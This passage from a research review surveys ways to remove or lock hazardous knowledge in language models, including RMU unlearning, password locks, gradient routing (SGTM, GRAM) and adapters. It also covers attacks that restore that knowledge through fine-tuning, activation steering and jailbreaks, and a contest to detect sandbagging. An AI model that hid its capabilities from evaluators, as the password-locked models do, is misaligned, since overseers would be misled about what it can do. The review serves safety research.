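| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
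| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Earlier methods did much worse. One lowered Zephyr's general score to 44.7 per cent but left its biology score at 59.5 per cent.

RMU also damaged neighbouring subjects, though the general averages don't show it. It removed introductory virology and basic computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep. When they tried the method on law, accuracy on the legal exams fell from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had meant to preserve, also fell, from 71.3 to 37.0. Economics was easier to separate from econometrics, which lost only about four points. Part of the problem is that the general Wikipedia text used to preserve other knowledge contains little harmless virology. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets closer to each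 subject, but training on them tended to teach the model the unwanted material again. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

At first the hazardous knowledge seemed to be gone. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations did little better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps still got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But the low scores were a little suspicious, because a model at 31 per cent on the biology questions does worse than one that always picks the longest answer. This suggests that the model can't process the questions properly, not merely that it lacks the facts.

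Li and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning on hacking material restored the cybersecurity knowledge. They considered this outside the method's purpose, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to customers. They proposed giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the full one.

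### How the knowledge came back

Restoring knowledge by fine-tuning on the forget set is ambiguous, because the fine-tuning might simply have taught the subject again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. If the fact is really gone, the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the true answer been 1949 instead of 1948. In the notation of information theory:

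I(unlearned weights; answer) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one could learn about the answer from the weights. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it from the model's answers. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and asked about 157 others. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so any it recovered must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

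They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with RMU and two other methods. This overstates recovery a little, because even a model that only guessed would get some answers right, but most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's general accuracy fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material.

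The result was different for made-up birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, which is close to guessing. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they can be sure the model had never seen them before. Deeb and Roger's result suggests that such tests overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

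In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. This version scored 29.9 per cent on biology, compared with 64.4 for the original. Fine-tuning it on ten harmless documents that didn't overlap with the tested knowledge raised the score to 61.6. Another attack cancelled a pattern in the model's activations without changing its weights, which raised the score to 64.7. An improved version of the jailbreak that had earlier produced gibberish raised it to 53.9.

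Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse hazardous questions, as developers ordinarily do. That model's score rose from 27.9 per cent to 57.0 per cent after the same ten documents, so RMU was slightly easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. They conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge. This fits the way RMU works, since it changes three early layers to disrupt the processing of a recognised subject and leaves the weights in all other layers unchanged.

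The attacks needed access to the weights, so they don't show that an ordinary customer of a private model could do the same. But Li and colleagues' plan would let customers fine-tune the unlearned model through the company's service, and this could accidentally undo the unlearning. The company could apply RMU again after each customer's fine-tuning, but that would somewhat degrade what the customer had just taught the model.

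### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have improved scores more than durability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) still described existing methods as suppressing capabilities that a few steps of fine-tuning could restore. The 2026 papers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and from Glarou and Jaggi suggest the same.

RMU remains a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presents a method that gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly better general performance. This is useful progress on precision, but the WMDP comparison measures forgetting by accuracy on the questions, and RMU had already done well on that measure before anyone attacked it.

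### Distilling the suppressed model

Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning last, but it required much more training. They first tested whether unlearning would last if a model behaved just like one that had never learned the capability. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the unwanted capability, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model still regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

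Another student, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the English-only model, was as slow to learn Korean as that model. The two students copied the same teacher equally well and differed only in whether they already had Korean in their weights.

A developer normally has no English-only model to copy, because making one would require filtering the data and retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore used a suppressed model as the teacher. MaxEnt, one of their unlearning methods, trains a model to assign equal probability to every possible next token in Korean text. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, and on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. They then trained a fresh student on this teacher's predictions. The teacher still had Korean somewhere in its weights, but its predictions on Korean text were nearly uniform, so the student had nothing to learn the language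 from.

Students trained from scratch resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Each attack fine-tuned the model for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean, and Lee and colleagues reported the result from the most successful of ten fine-tuning settings. They got similar results when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. However, a student can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a teacher that had lost much of its addition and subtraction but kept a little multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning less well.

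Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the model only partly. Their method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The student starts from:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0, the suppressed model is unchanged, and as α approaches 1, less of it remains. (β sets the size of the noise, which mattered much less.) A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of everything else, so the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch, and the developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

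The results were weaker on a real model with hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. UNDO made relearning harder in every case, but even mild damage, with α at 0.25, lowered general exam accuracy from 55 to 49 per cent. With α at 0.6, the repaired model scored 25 per cent, no better than guessing. On durability and general performance together, UNDO was about as good as the other methods, whereas it had been clearly better on Korean and arithmetic.

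Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They had the resources for only 300 million tokens of distillation, or 0.015 per cent of what Google had used to train Gemma, while their Korean experiment needed about 35 per cent of the original training text at the higher α. Their explanation is plausible, and a large developer could easily test it. Until one does, the evidence that distillation removes a capability thoroughly and with little compute comes from models with at most 300 million parameters.

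For a full-sized variant, the method costs 60 to 80 per cent as much as a new training run, so it loses most of the savings that made unlearning attractive, although it still avoids the labelling. The method makes more sense for small models. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and suppressing virology in the teacher first could give the student a more durable handicap at little extra cost.

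### Models locked with a password

A password lock deliberately hides a capability, whereas unlearning is meant to erase it but usually fails. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a certain password, to test whether evaluators could find a skill that a model has but doesn't show. Researchers can check the answer by entering the password and seeing what the model can do.

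To lock a capable model with a password, the researchers fine-tuned it on two sets of examples. These taught it to give strong answers when the prompt included the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In programming, without the password, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion.

Locking a model's skills behind a password is, in principle, an easy way to get two variants from one set of weights, with only trusted users given the password. But the locks were weak. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice exams took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter conveys much less than a whole program. Even when each subject had its own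 password, demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others. Demonstrations from a subject that wasn't locked didn't help much.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to restore skills without demonstrations, by rewarding the model for correct answers. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes produced an answer good enough to reward. A model that imitated Pythia-1B at mathematics gave few correct answers to reward.

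A lock added at the end of training may come off easily because fine-tuning makes only shallow changes. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. When they built the lock in from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small.

Newer work has made the locks look weaker still. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They adjusted the models' activations while the models ran and left the weights alone. They measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked performance this closed:

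share recovered = (accuracy after the adjustment − locked accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

On multiple-choice questions, the share recovered was between 94 and 101 per cent for all eleven models, about the same as with fine-tuning. The lock seemed to work like a switch, with performance staying low until the adjustment passed a threshold and then rising sharply. An adjustment derived from school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that a lock had hidden, so one mechanism apparently controlled both. Recovery was less reliable for programming, particularly in a general-purpose model.

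These figures overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers took their target activations from the same models running with the password. Le and colleagues say that a few examples of honest performance could be used instead. The adjustment also failed on models that combined a password lock with circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations again each time the model runs. This result is encouraging only for this particular attack, since *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning defeated circuit breaking as well.

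### Telling a missing skill from a hidden one

Greenblatt and colleagues define terms that help separate the cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but couldn't include a French dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. A password-locked model possesses its skill without exhibiting it by default.

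These definitions suit a model that people can reach only through prompts. They leave out skills that brief fine-tuning can recover but prompts can't, which matter for anyone who has the weights. For an open-weight variant, a better measure is how much fine-tuning it takes to recover a skill.

How an evaluator should check for a suppressed capability depends on whether it consists of facts or a skill. For facts, Deeb and Roger's test gives the clearest answer, because the recovered facts could not have come from the retraining. The test doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide the skill into pieces so independent that practice on some reveals nothing about the rest. For a skill, an evaluator can instead measure how much retraining the model needs to regain it, as Lee and colleagues did. But this requires a comparison model trained on filtered data, and developers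 use unlearning to avoid training one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, or concealing ability during a test, run at the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two with password locks and three harmless decoys, some of which had odd habits such as using double negatives. A second team tried to find the locked models. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' activations, it correctly identified one locked model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three decoys.

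The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both locked models. But it sometimes improved the decoys too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had concealed capabilities. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any concealment before they measure a model, whether or not they have detected it. The contest involved only one team of evaluators and a handful of models, too few to estimate an error rate.

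An evaluator can be much more confident that a skill is hidden than that it is absent. Even if Deeb and Roger's test recovers no facts, the unlearning may have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, which they acknowledge the test could miss. A developer checking its own variant has an advantage because it knows how it handicapped the model and can compare the variant with the original.

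Good demonstrations may also be hard to find. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed the weaker model but often remained far below their own original ability. If a model's hidden skill exceeds what any available expert can demonstrate, an evaluator may recover only part of it and mistake that part for the model's full ability.

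## One training run that yields many variants

Data filtering has produced the most durable handicaps so far, but it needs a separate training run for every capability profile. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this cost prohibitive for the largest models.

Gradient routing is meant to achieve the same durability with a single training run on all the data, including dangerous subjects. Switching off the part of the network that stores knowledge of a subject should leave a model much like one never trained on it.

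### Choosing where a model learns

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight, so what the model learns from virology papers ends up in the same weights as what it learns from recipes and news reports.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed this by adding masks, which are numbers that depend on the label attached to the text. In simplified form:

change to a weight = −η × mask(label of the text, weight) × gradient

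Here η is the size of a training step. A mask of 1 lets the text update the weight as usual, and a mask of 0 blocks the update. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, so the masks restrict only which weights change in response to its errors.

To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a model, routed the subject's text to them during training, and deleted them afterwards. A short round of fine-tuning on other text repaired the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as text to forget. The resulting model's loss on those stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. On the other stories it was 1.67, compared with 1.59. The gap on the other stories nearly disappeared when forest stories made up 5 per cent of the data instead of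 21 per cent. The model was almost as slow to relearn forest stories as one that had never seen any, whereas a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a subject, relearned them almost at once.

The method needed careful tuning because the developer has to choose which text to route, where to route it and how strong to make the masks. Cloud and colleagues found it hard to balance thorough removal against good performance on everything else.

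### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a stricter version called Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few neurons and other components in every layer for the unwanted subject, and follows two rules during training:

- When the text has a label for the unwanted subject, the whole model predicts it but only the reserved weights learn from it.
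- When the text has a confident label for something else, the program sets the reserved weights to zero before the model predicts it, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

Text without a confident label trains the whole model in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text, were the forget set. For this set, the researchers reserved only 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's main block and one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. For comparison, they trained one model on data without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another on data that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict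 filter).

The compute penalty measures the damage to a model's knowledge of each subject. It is the share of its training computation that an ordinary model could have gone without and still done as well as the damaged model. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was 5 or 6 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models had no such penalty, because the training time saved by filtering was used for extra general articles. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, SGTM's penalty was 38 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the weak filter and 67 per cent for the strict one. On biology it was 99 per cent, slightly more than either filter achieved.

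The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion), and an attacker would have needed about two-thirds of that amount to undo SGTM. A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, but SGTM still resisted relearning for about as long as the weak filter when the researchers compared it with filtered models equally poor at general knowledge.

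SGTM was worse at producing the other variant, which keeps its knowledge of biology. The model already had an 85 per cent penalty on biology before the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, so a trusted laboratory would have received a model that knew little biology. Looser masks and a larger reserved area reduced this penalty to 30 per cent, and zeroing the reserved weights still raised it to 88 per cent. A developer who wants both variants therefore has to accept slightly less thorough removal.

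### A core with removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aimed to make both variants useful, and to do so for several subjects at once. Most of them work at the software company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. They call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

Each layer of a language model includes a block of neurons that processes every token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps a full-sized block as the core and places a small block, or auxiliary module, beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

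h_out = Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the information that enters the layer, h_out is what leaves it, and Eᵢ is the calculation that block i performs. The switch mᵢ is 1 when block i is on and 0 when it is off. Block 1 is the core and is always on. In a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order, the settings (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) give a variant that has knowledge of virology but not of the other three subjects.

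The label on each batch of training text determines which blocks take part. In the largest set of experiments, the rules were:

| Training text | Blocks that predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | The virology module always; the core and all other shared weights half the time |
| General | Core, plus one randomly chosen module a fifth of the time | Everything that took part |

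Roland and colleagues let the core learn from some virology text because specialised text also improves general understanding, and because the module works better with a core that has some familiarity with the subject. However, the more often the core learns from such text, the more of the subject remains after the module is removed. They also occasionally use a random module on general text. Otherwise, the core would learn to handle such text only on its own, and its performance on ordinary requests would fall whenever a customer had a module switched on.

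After training, the developer can serve any profile by setting the switches. Each of the four modules can be on or off independently of the others, so the number of profiles is:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

One of the 16 variants has no modules, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has all four. Filtering would need 16 training runs to produce the same set, or 32 with a fifth subject. With GRAM, adding a fifth subject takes one more small module in the same run. The company also saves on operation because it can keep one model in memory and set the switches for each customer instead of running a separate model for every profile.

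### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measured each variant by asking how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted a subject equally well. The ordinary model, or baseline, learns from all the data. Their compute ratio is:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the variant's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss

To find the number of steps, they fitted a curve to the baseline's loss during training:

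loss after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

A, s₀ and α are constants that fit the curve to one subject. Turning the formula round gives the number of steps for any loss:

steps = (A ÷ loss)^(1/α) − s₀

Suppose that the curve for virology has A = 20, α = 0.2 and s₀ = 0, and that the baseline finishes training with a loss of 3.17. With its virology module off, the variant has a loss of 3.51. The calculation is then:

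- baseline: (20 ÷ 3.17)⁵ ≈ 10,000 steps
- variant: (20 ÷ 3.51)⁵ ≈ 6,000 steps
- compute ratio: 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.60

The variant predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60 per cent of the way through training. This doesn't mean that it has learned 60 per cent of virology. Much of any scientific paper is ordinary English and common scientific phrasing, which a model can predict without having learned the subject. Even perfect filtering therefore leaves a ratio well above zero, so the useful comparison is with a filtered model's ratio.

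### From children's stories to virology papers

The first experiment used two million short children's stories in 48 labelled categories. Four categories, including alien encounters and stories about a deadline, had their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. To get the same profiles by filtering, Roland and colleagues trained five models, one with none of the four topics and four with one topic each. They also tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt, as well as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that they trained on top of a filtered model. The table shows average compute ratios.

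| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about two points of filtering in every column, using a fifth of the training computation. The topics removed with MaxEnt came back almost completely. The researchers also gave the GRAM model a story opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model continued with a small alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

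On the same stories, the results depended heavily on whether the core learned from the four special topics. Their average ratio after removal was 0.69 when the core never learned from them and 0.89 when it always did. In the latter case, fine-tuning raised the ratio to 0.97, so the handicap had almost no durability. But letting the core always learn from these topics also raised general performance from 0.90 to 0.97, so a developer has to choose a point between the two extremes. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, the kept topics stayed clearly ahead of the removed ones, although removal became a little less thorough as each topic's share of the data shrank.

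Their second experiment used real dual-use subjects and a model with 800 million parameters. The model was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four sensitive subjects. The specialised code was in Lisp, a rare language that stood in for a company's private software. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering did, both on general text and on the subjects it kept or removed. Virology had a ratio of about 0.98 with its module on, so GRAM avoids SGTM's problem of a trusted variant that lacks the knowledge it is supposed to have. When the researchers turned the module up gradually, virology performance rose gradually and general performance stayed the same, so a developer could also offer partial access.

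In example sentences, removal mainly affected technical terms. The model without virology was worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral", but about as good as before at ordinary grammar. A developer would want this pattern, since general damage to the model would make it worse at predicting every word.

For the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. They compared GRAM with filtering on one profile, which kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The two methods gave similar results at every size. For both, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while general performance held steady. The researchers suggest that a small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which it can do from any text, while a larger one gains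 more from facts that appear only in specialised text. They trained each of the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches.

This trend is measured against increasingly strong baselines. Roland and colleagues note in their summary that, in absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the subjects removed from them. A developer worried that a model could help someone make a weapon cares about its absolute ability, so the falling ratio is encouraging for the method but is little evidence of whether a very large model without its virology module would be safe.

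### Training data with missing labels

Routing and filtering both depend on labels, and nobody can label every document in a training set correctly. If a filter misses a document, what the model learns from it becomes part of the model's general knowledge, whereas a routed model may still store much of what it learns from a missed document in the right module.

Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding the labels on a random half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as general, so half the sensitive material stayed in. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it. With the sensitive subjects removed, the compute ratio on them was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

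The proposed explanation is absorption, an idea Cloud and colleagues put forward in 2024. Training on labelled virology papers first teaches the virology module to recognise features of the subject, such as the names of viral proteins. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, these features activate and contribute much of the prediction. Training makes the largest adjustments to the weights that contributed to the prediction, so the module learns more from the paper than the core does. The module gets better at virology as a result and contributes even more to predicting the next such paper.

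Cloud and colleagues had seen signs of this in two earlier experiments. In one, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activations. Related but unrouted words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position. In the other, they routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", in a model with 700 million parameters. After they deleted the target neurons and briefly retrained the model, its loss on biology papers was still 0.18 above the original level, while its loss on ordinary web text was only 0.03 higher. This comparison favours the method, because they repaired the model with varied web text and then retrained it on only two biology documents. But the increase on biology papers was still 0.17 when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, which suggests that routing a few words affected the rest of the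 subject.

*Beyond Data Filtering* has the most direct evidence. The researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted language, and left 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, although it had been trained on 144 million unlabelled ones. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers also found that, without masks, new Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights.

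Leakage could be much higher for a real dual-use subject, because virology is harder to separate from the rest of biology than Spanish is from English. The missing labels in these experiments were also random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. If it always overlooked laboratory protocols, for example, the module would have no labelled protocols to start learning from. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work and say that they have not tested absorption directly in GRAM. To make the half-labelled experiment work, they also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size, and they reported results only with every module off, so it is unclear how well a trusted user's variant would perform with half the labels missing.

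### LoRA adapters as removable capabilities

A simpler way to get several variants is to train one model on filtered data and add the sensitive subjects afterwards. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used way to do this, leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and modifies their effect by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The developer trains one adapter for each subject and loads it only for customers who should have access to that subject, while everyone else gets the filtered model.

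Adapters worked as well as GRAM in most of Roland and colleagues' comparisons. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the two methods performed about equally on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and were equally hard to attack by fine-tuning. Adapters also did as well as filtering at every size up to 5 billion parameters. In the story experiment, they removed topics more thoroughly than GRAM did, but general performance was weaker because part of the fixed training budget went to the adapters.

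Adapters also have practical advantages. The shared model never learns from text labeled sensitive, whereas GRAM's core learns from some of it. Developers who discover a new dangerous subject in the training data would have to retrain with either method, but they can add a subject later by training another adapter without changing the rest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

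GRAM did better in two situations, the first being when a customer needs several subjects. With all four modules on, it performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four active. Loading all four adapters together made performance worse on every subject and on general text. This makes adapters less suitable for producing 16 profiles, since 11 of them combine two or more subjects. The developer could train a separate adapter for each combination, but would lose some of the savings.

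The second difference appears when labels are missing. In the half-labelled experiment, adapters did no better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.85, because the shared model had already learned from the unlabelled half. This difference is probably the more important one, since customers who need several sensitive subjects may be rare, but every large training set has labelling errors.

The comparison may also favor adapters, because each sensitive subject had only 40 million tokens and adapters learn well from small amounts of text. An adapter might not have room for everything in a much larger dataset. The shape of the extra weights matters less than when they are trained. The results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, or replaced the adapters with GRAM-style blocks.

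### Removing one source among millions

Modules and adapters both suit a short list of broad subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) point out that giving each data source its own part of the network becomes impractical with millions of sources, and that complete separation stops the model from learning what the sources have in common.

Their alternative, called NULLs, lets the parts overlap. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. A small group of neurons in each layer was active for every article. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title chose another 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, so the same title always activated the same neurons. Facts that appeared in only one article tended to be stored in that article's neurons, and facts from many articles in the shared group.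 Turning off an article's neurons made the model forget the facts unique to that article and keep the others, much as if it had been retrained without the article.

Removing a single article suits a publisher that has withdrawn it, but works poorly for a dangerous subject, because a fact about viruses that appears in several articles remains after any one of them is removed. A developer could instead treat the whole subject as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, and their model resisted the kind of relearning that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. They did not test a dual-use subject.

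### From experiments to products

The attacks on GRAM were small. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages for each removed subject, or about half a million tokens, roughly the length of fifty scientific papers. The SGTM test used 92 million tokens, and *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more text or computation should be able to recover part of a removed subject, even from a filtered model.

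Resistance to fine-tuning grew with model size partly because the attack stayed the same size, as the researchers acknowledge. Half a million tokens equalled about 22 per cent of the baseline's training text on each sensitive subject at 50 million parameters, but about 0.2 per cent at 5 billion. With a larger model, a given collection of papers still gets an attacker less far towards the full model's performance, but an attacker who has the weights can collect more papers.

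This matters less for a model that stays on a company's servers, because customers can't fine-tune the weights unless the company lets them. The company still needs to protect the switches, since the complete model contains every module. Before an open-weight release, it could delete the sensitive modules, and people who downloaded the model would have to teach it the subject again.

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody has tested whether a GRAM model can plan a laboratory procedure or find a flaw in a program, with its modules on or off. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on tasks, but two models with similar average loss can differ greatly in a particular skill. A model might lose the vocabulary of cybersecurity papers but keep most of its ability to break into a computer, because it could have learned that ability from ordinary code.

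This possibility is more serious because the researchers assigned labels by source. Papers from the security, networking and operating-systems sections of a research archive counted as cybersecurity, while web pages and mainstream code counted as general regardless of topic. The filtered models had the same general data, so the comparison between methods is fair, but both methods targeted only the specialist literature and left in what the model learned about cybersecurity from general data. Tighter labels would catch more of this material, but where a dangerous skill overlaps with useful ones, removing the module would also remove some of the useful skills.

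The models had also not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, as commercial models are, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether doing so would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. If the fine-tuning data contained virology questions, for instance, the core might start to learn the answers. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used routing during this later stage in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to stop them cheating on tasks rather than to remove knowledge. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

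### Models that keep learning

Every method that removes knowledge before release depends on the model not regaining it afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model could answer questions about a subject filtered out of its training data when the prompt contained the relevant text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts the same weakness in SGTM. A future model that keeps learning while people use it, or that reasons well enough to work out missing facts from related ones, could rebuild a deleted module's contents by itself.

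In the version of the GRAM announcement they posted on the forum LessWrong, Roland and colleagues open with this objection and a reply. They accept that the problem applies equally to GRAM and to data filtering, then focus on a model that reads large amounts of virology in its prompt. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor the prompt and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The attack is also more expensive, because the model has to process perhaps millions of tokens of virology to make up for the missing knowledge.

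Both points are reasonable for a private model today. Monitoring is easier when an attacker has to supply a library of virology papers than when one cleverly worded question is enough. But the first point makes the handicap depend on a classifier, one of the safeguards that removal was supposed to make less critical. A classifier also offers no protection once people have the weights. The second point weakens as processing long documents gets cheaper.

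The reply also leaves out the harder case, in which a model stores what it learns in its weights. Such a model could read about virology while doing permitted work for one customer and use the knowledge for the next. A developer might extend gradient routing to this later learning, so that new virology knowledge goes into a module most customers can't use. That would require labelling text as the model encounters it, and absorption might help with any virology the labels missed. Roland and colleagues have not tested this, since their modules learn only during pretraining.

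## Biological models trained without viruses

Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of written language, have published what they removed from the training data. Most developers of text models say little about what they filter out. Many biological models are open-weight, so outsiders can try to defeat the filtering, and they are small enough for researchers to train the same model with and without the removed data.

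### How a model learns from sequences

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that a genome language model learns to predict the next letter, much like a text model learns to predict the next word. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. A protein language model such as ESM-2 learns by filling in hidden amino acids.

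This teaches the model some biology because evolution weeds out harmful changes. If nearly every version of an enzyme has the same amino acid at one position, the model comes to expect it there. To estimate what a mutation would do, researchers compare two probabilities:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A strongly negative score suggests the mutation would damage the protein. These scores help doctors interpret genetic variants in patients. For a virus, they could help a vaccine designer anticipate new strains, but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

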